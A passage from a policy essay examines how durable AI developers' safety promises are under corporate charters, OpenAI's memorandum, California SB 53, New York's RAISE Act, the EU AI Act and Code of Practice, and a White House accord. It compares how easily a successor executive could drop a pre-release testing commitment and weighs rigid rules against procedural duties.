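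Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports Weissman's view. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, was slightly more positive. According to Obsolete, he counted the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt releases as "silver linings".

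In one clause of the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to publish its 2018 Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a careful rival. The memorandum describes the Charter as the principles that the company will use to carry out its mission. A future chief executive therefore cannot take the text off the website without risking a dispute with California. But the clause does much more to keep the promise public than to make OpenAI follow it, because OpenAI still decides whether a rival qualifies.

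OpenAI's rules are easier for outsiders to read and for an official to enforce than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's trustees are further from the business they oversee.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it decides that its safeguards are good enough, and who inside the company makes sure staff follow the rules.

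SB 53 mostly leaves the content of those rules to the developer. A company may set a high or low threshold and may change it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

That is a small sum for these companies. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. The law probably has a greater effect on honesty. It forbids materially false statements about how a developer is following its framework, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. A successor who quietly lets a norm lapse now risks being reported by her own staff.

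The law may also make frameworks vaguer by giving cautious companies a reason to promise less. Before 2026, a company that promised four weeks of outside testing but gave testers two risked only embarrassment. Now it risks a lawsuit, and its lawyers can remove that risk by promising "appropriate" testing instead.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The version that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, the strictest founding norm in the bill, before it had applied to any model and while the legislators who wrote it were still in office.

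Illinois's SB 315 concerns yearly audits, which can check what a company does as well as what its policies say. An auditor who can read test logs and interview staff may notice that a four-week evaluation now takes two days. Audits can also become routine, especially if the company chooses and pays the auditor. How well they work depends largely on whether the auditor can lose the work by writing a critical report.

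A state legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary majority, with the governor's signature. Congress can also override them with a federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order cannot repeal a statute, but it can make a state's lawyers more cautious about enforcing one.

### The European Union's law and code

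The EU's AI Act is the hardest of these instruments to repeal. The European Commission would have to propose the change, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would both have to accept it, and no single election can replace all of them.

The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations does. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model from the European market. thezvi quotes Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September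 2026 as $35 billion, which would make its largest possible fine about $1.05 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed at least the safety and security chapter, but Meta refused. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. If its next chief executive withdraws from the Code, the company's duties under the Act remain, and it must show compliance some other way.

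This makes the Code more durable than an ordinary voluntary pledge, because a company gains very little by leaving it. It also gives the AI Office a lot of discretion. If the Office has few staff, or their superiors want to avoid a quarrel with Washington, the staff can accept reports with little detail without anyone amending the Act.

### The White House accord and the evaluator pledges

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so any of the six companies could drop its commitments without going to court, and a new president could ignore it.

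The accord may still affect what companies do while it lasts. It gives six competitors reason to expect similar behaviour from one another, and OpenAI cited it when signing agreements with outside assessors. But those expectations depend heavily on a president whose term ends in January 2029. A company that signed mainly to please him would have no reason to continue afterwards, unless it had found the auditor useful.

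The developers' promises to host outside evaluators began two weeks earlier, when Amodei offered to do so and Altman promised to match him. At that point, either chief executive could have withdrawn his promise. The promises have since become somewhat firmer. OpenAI has signed contracts, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to embedded evaluators, though not to slowing down unless the whole industry does.

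Investors can sue over material statements in a prospectus that were false when the company made them. A promise to admit evaluators would be grounds for such a suit if the company never intended to keep it, but not if a successor inherited the plan in good faith and later changed her mind. The contracts bind her more tightly, but only until they expire.

### One promise in five places

Suppose a company's founder promises not to release any model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen until outside testers have tried for four weeks to defeat its safeguards and failed. After the founder leaves, a rival releases a similar model, and the new chief executive wants to release the company's without waiting for the testers.

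| Where the promise is | Whose agreement she needs | Notice she must give | Who can enforce it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Nobody's | None | Almost nobody, unless it deceived customers |
| Safety framework | Whoever the framework says can revise it | Whatever the company has promised | The company itself |
| Framework covered by SB 53 | The same people | New text and reasons within 30 days after the change | California's attorney general |
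| Corporate charter | The directors and a majority of the voting shares, or more if the charter says so | Notice of the stockholders' vote | Stockholders, in court |
| Statute | A majority of legislators and usually the governor or president | As long as the bill takes | The officials whom the statute names |

With the blog post, she can release the model today and say nothing. If journalists notice, she can explain that circumstances have changed.

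If a company has put a promise in a published framework, a new chief executive who wants to abandon it has to revise the framework first or break it openly. At OpenAI, the safety advisers would make a recommendation on the revision and the chief executive would decide, so she might be approving her own request. Abandoning the promise would still be more embarrassing than if it were not in a framework, because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

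SB 53 adds little delay. A successor who wants to drop a test could approve a revised framework on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. She would have to publish a report with the release summarising the risk assessments and any outside testing, but she could wait almost a month to publish her reasons for changing the framework. The law would penalise her for skipping a test that her framework still required, so it pushes her to revise the framework openly, which at least lets legislators and customers see that the norm has gone.

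A charter provision would slow an outside chief executive much more. Under Delaware law, the directors must approve an amendment and the stockholders must then vote on it. At a company built like Anthropic, the trust's directors could refuse to put the amendment forward, and the founders' 50.1% would matter in the stockholder vote. She would have to persuade both groups, and neither would owe her its position. But companies rarely put anything so specific in a charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and she could argue that her release was responsible.

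To repeal a statute, she would need legislators to pass a bill while opponents campaigned against it. That could take years, and by then the model would be obsolete. Her best hope might be officials who choose not to enforce the law, as the consumer finance bureau's acting directors did.

In all five cases, the successor could also keep the wording of the promise but change what it means in practice. She might hire less skilled testers, or give them a version of the model that refuses more requests than the one on sale. A charter or statute that requires only "outside testing" permits this, just as a blog post does. More exact wording would prevent it but would go out of date sooner.

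### The case against rigid rules

Founders of AI oversight bodies know less about the technology than their successors will, so founders who make their rules hard to change may preserve their mistakes along with their good intentions.

The computing thresholds are especially open to policy drift. If better methods let a new company build a dangerous model with only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, SB 53 would not cover it. Drift can also mean that expensive tests continue for models that nobody fears any longer.

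One approach is to schedule reviews. SB 53 makes large developers review their frameworks every year, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions. This ensures that someone reviews the numbers in those definitions, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations. Regular reviews also give companies repeated chances to ask for weaker rules.

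A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This makes them decide, but it favors anyone who prefers no law to the current one. In the earlier example of a rule at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the successor who wanted 1 could not lower it because his colleague who wanted 7 refused. If the rule lapses to 0 unless both renew it, the successor who wants 1 can refuse to renew it at 5 and will accept no more than about 2. America's 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year sunset clause, and it expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

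Sunset clauses make more sense for powers than for protections, because the people who lose when a safety rule expires may never hear about it. If the founders' special share at Anthropic eventually expires, as thezvi expects, the people who lose will be those who held the power.

A third approach fixes the procedure and leaves the thresholds open. A law might require independent testers to examine every new model before release, publish their main findings and send them to a named official who must decide within a set time. Staff could then revise the tests as models changed. The EU comes closest to this. The Act sets the basic duties, the Commission can update the computing threshold unless Parliament or the member states object, and the Code supplies the details. The House bill to put the American testing centre into law does less, because it would establish the centre without requiring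 it to publish.

When a rule leaves its thresholds open, a successor who dislikes delays could keep every step of the procedure but set the threshold so high that no model reaches it. Founders can limit this risk by making the rule easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release that the thresholds allow, but the memorandum does not give it the power to approve one that they forbid.

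A rule that officials can only tighten will eventually become too strict, and a company or government may then abandon it altogether. Critics of the nuclear regulator made much the same complaint for decades before the president ordered a wholesale revision. A better rule would let officials loosen a threshold if they first published their evidence and gave outsiders time to challenge it. That would have allowed the recombinant DNA committee to relax its laboratory rules as the evidence came in, and made it harder for Anthropic to narrow its security standard eight days before applying it.

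The objection to rigidity is therefore strong against numerical thresholds and lists of dangers, which founders are likely to get wrong, but much weaker against duties to give notice, publish reasons and let somebody outside the company examine the model. Those duties don't depend on how models work, and a founder who got the first threshold wrong would need them in order to discover the mistake.
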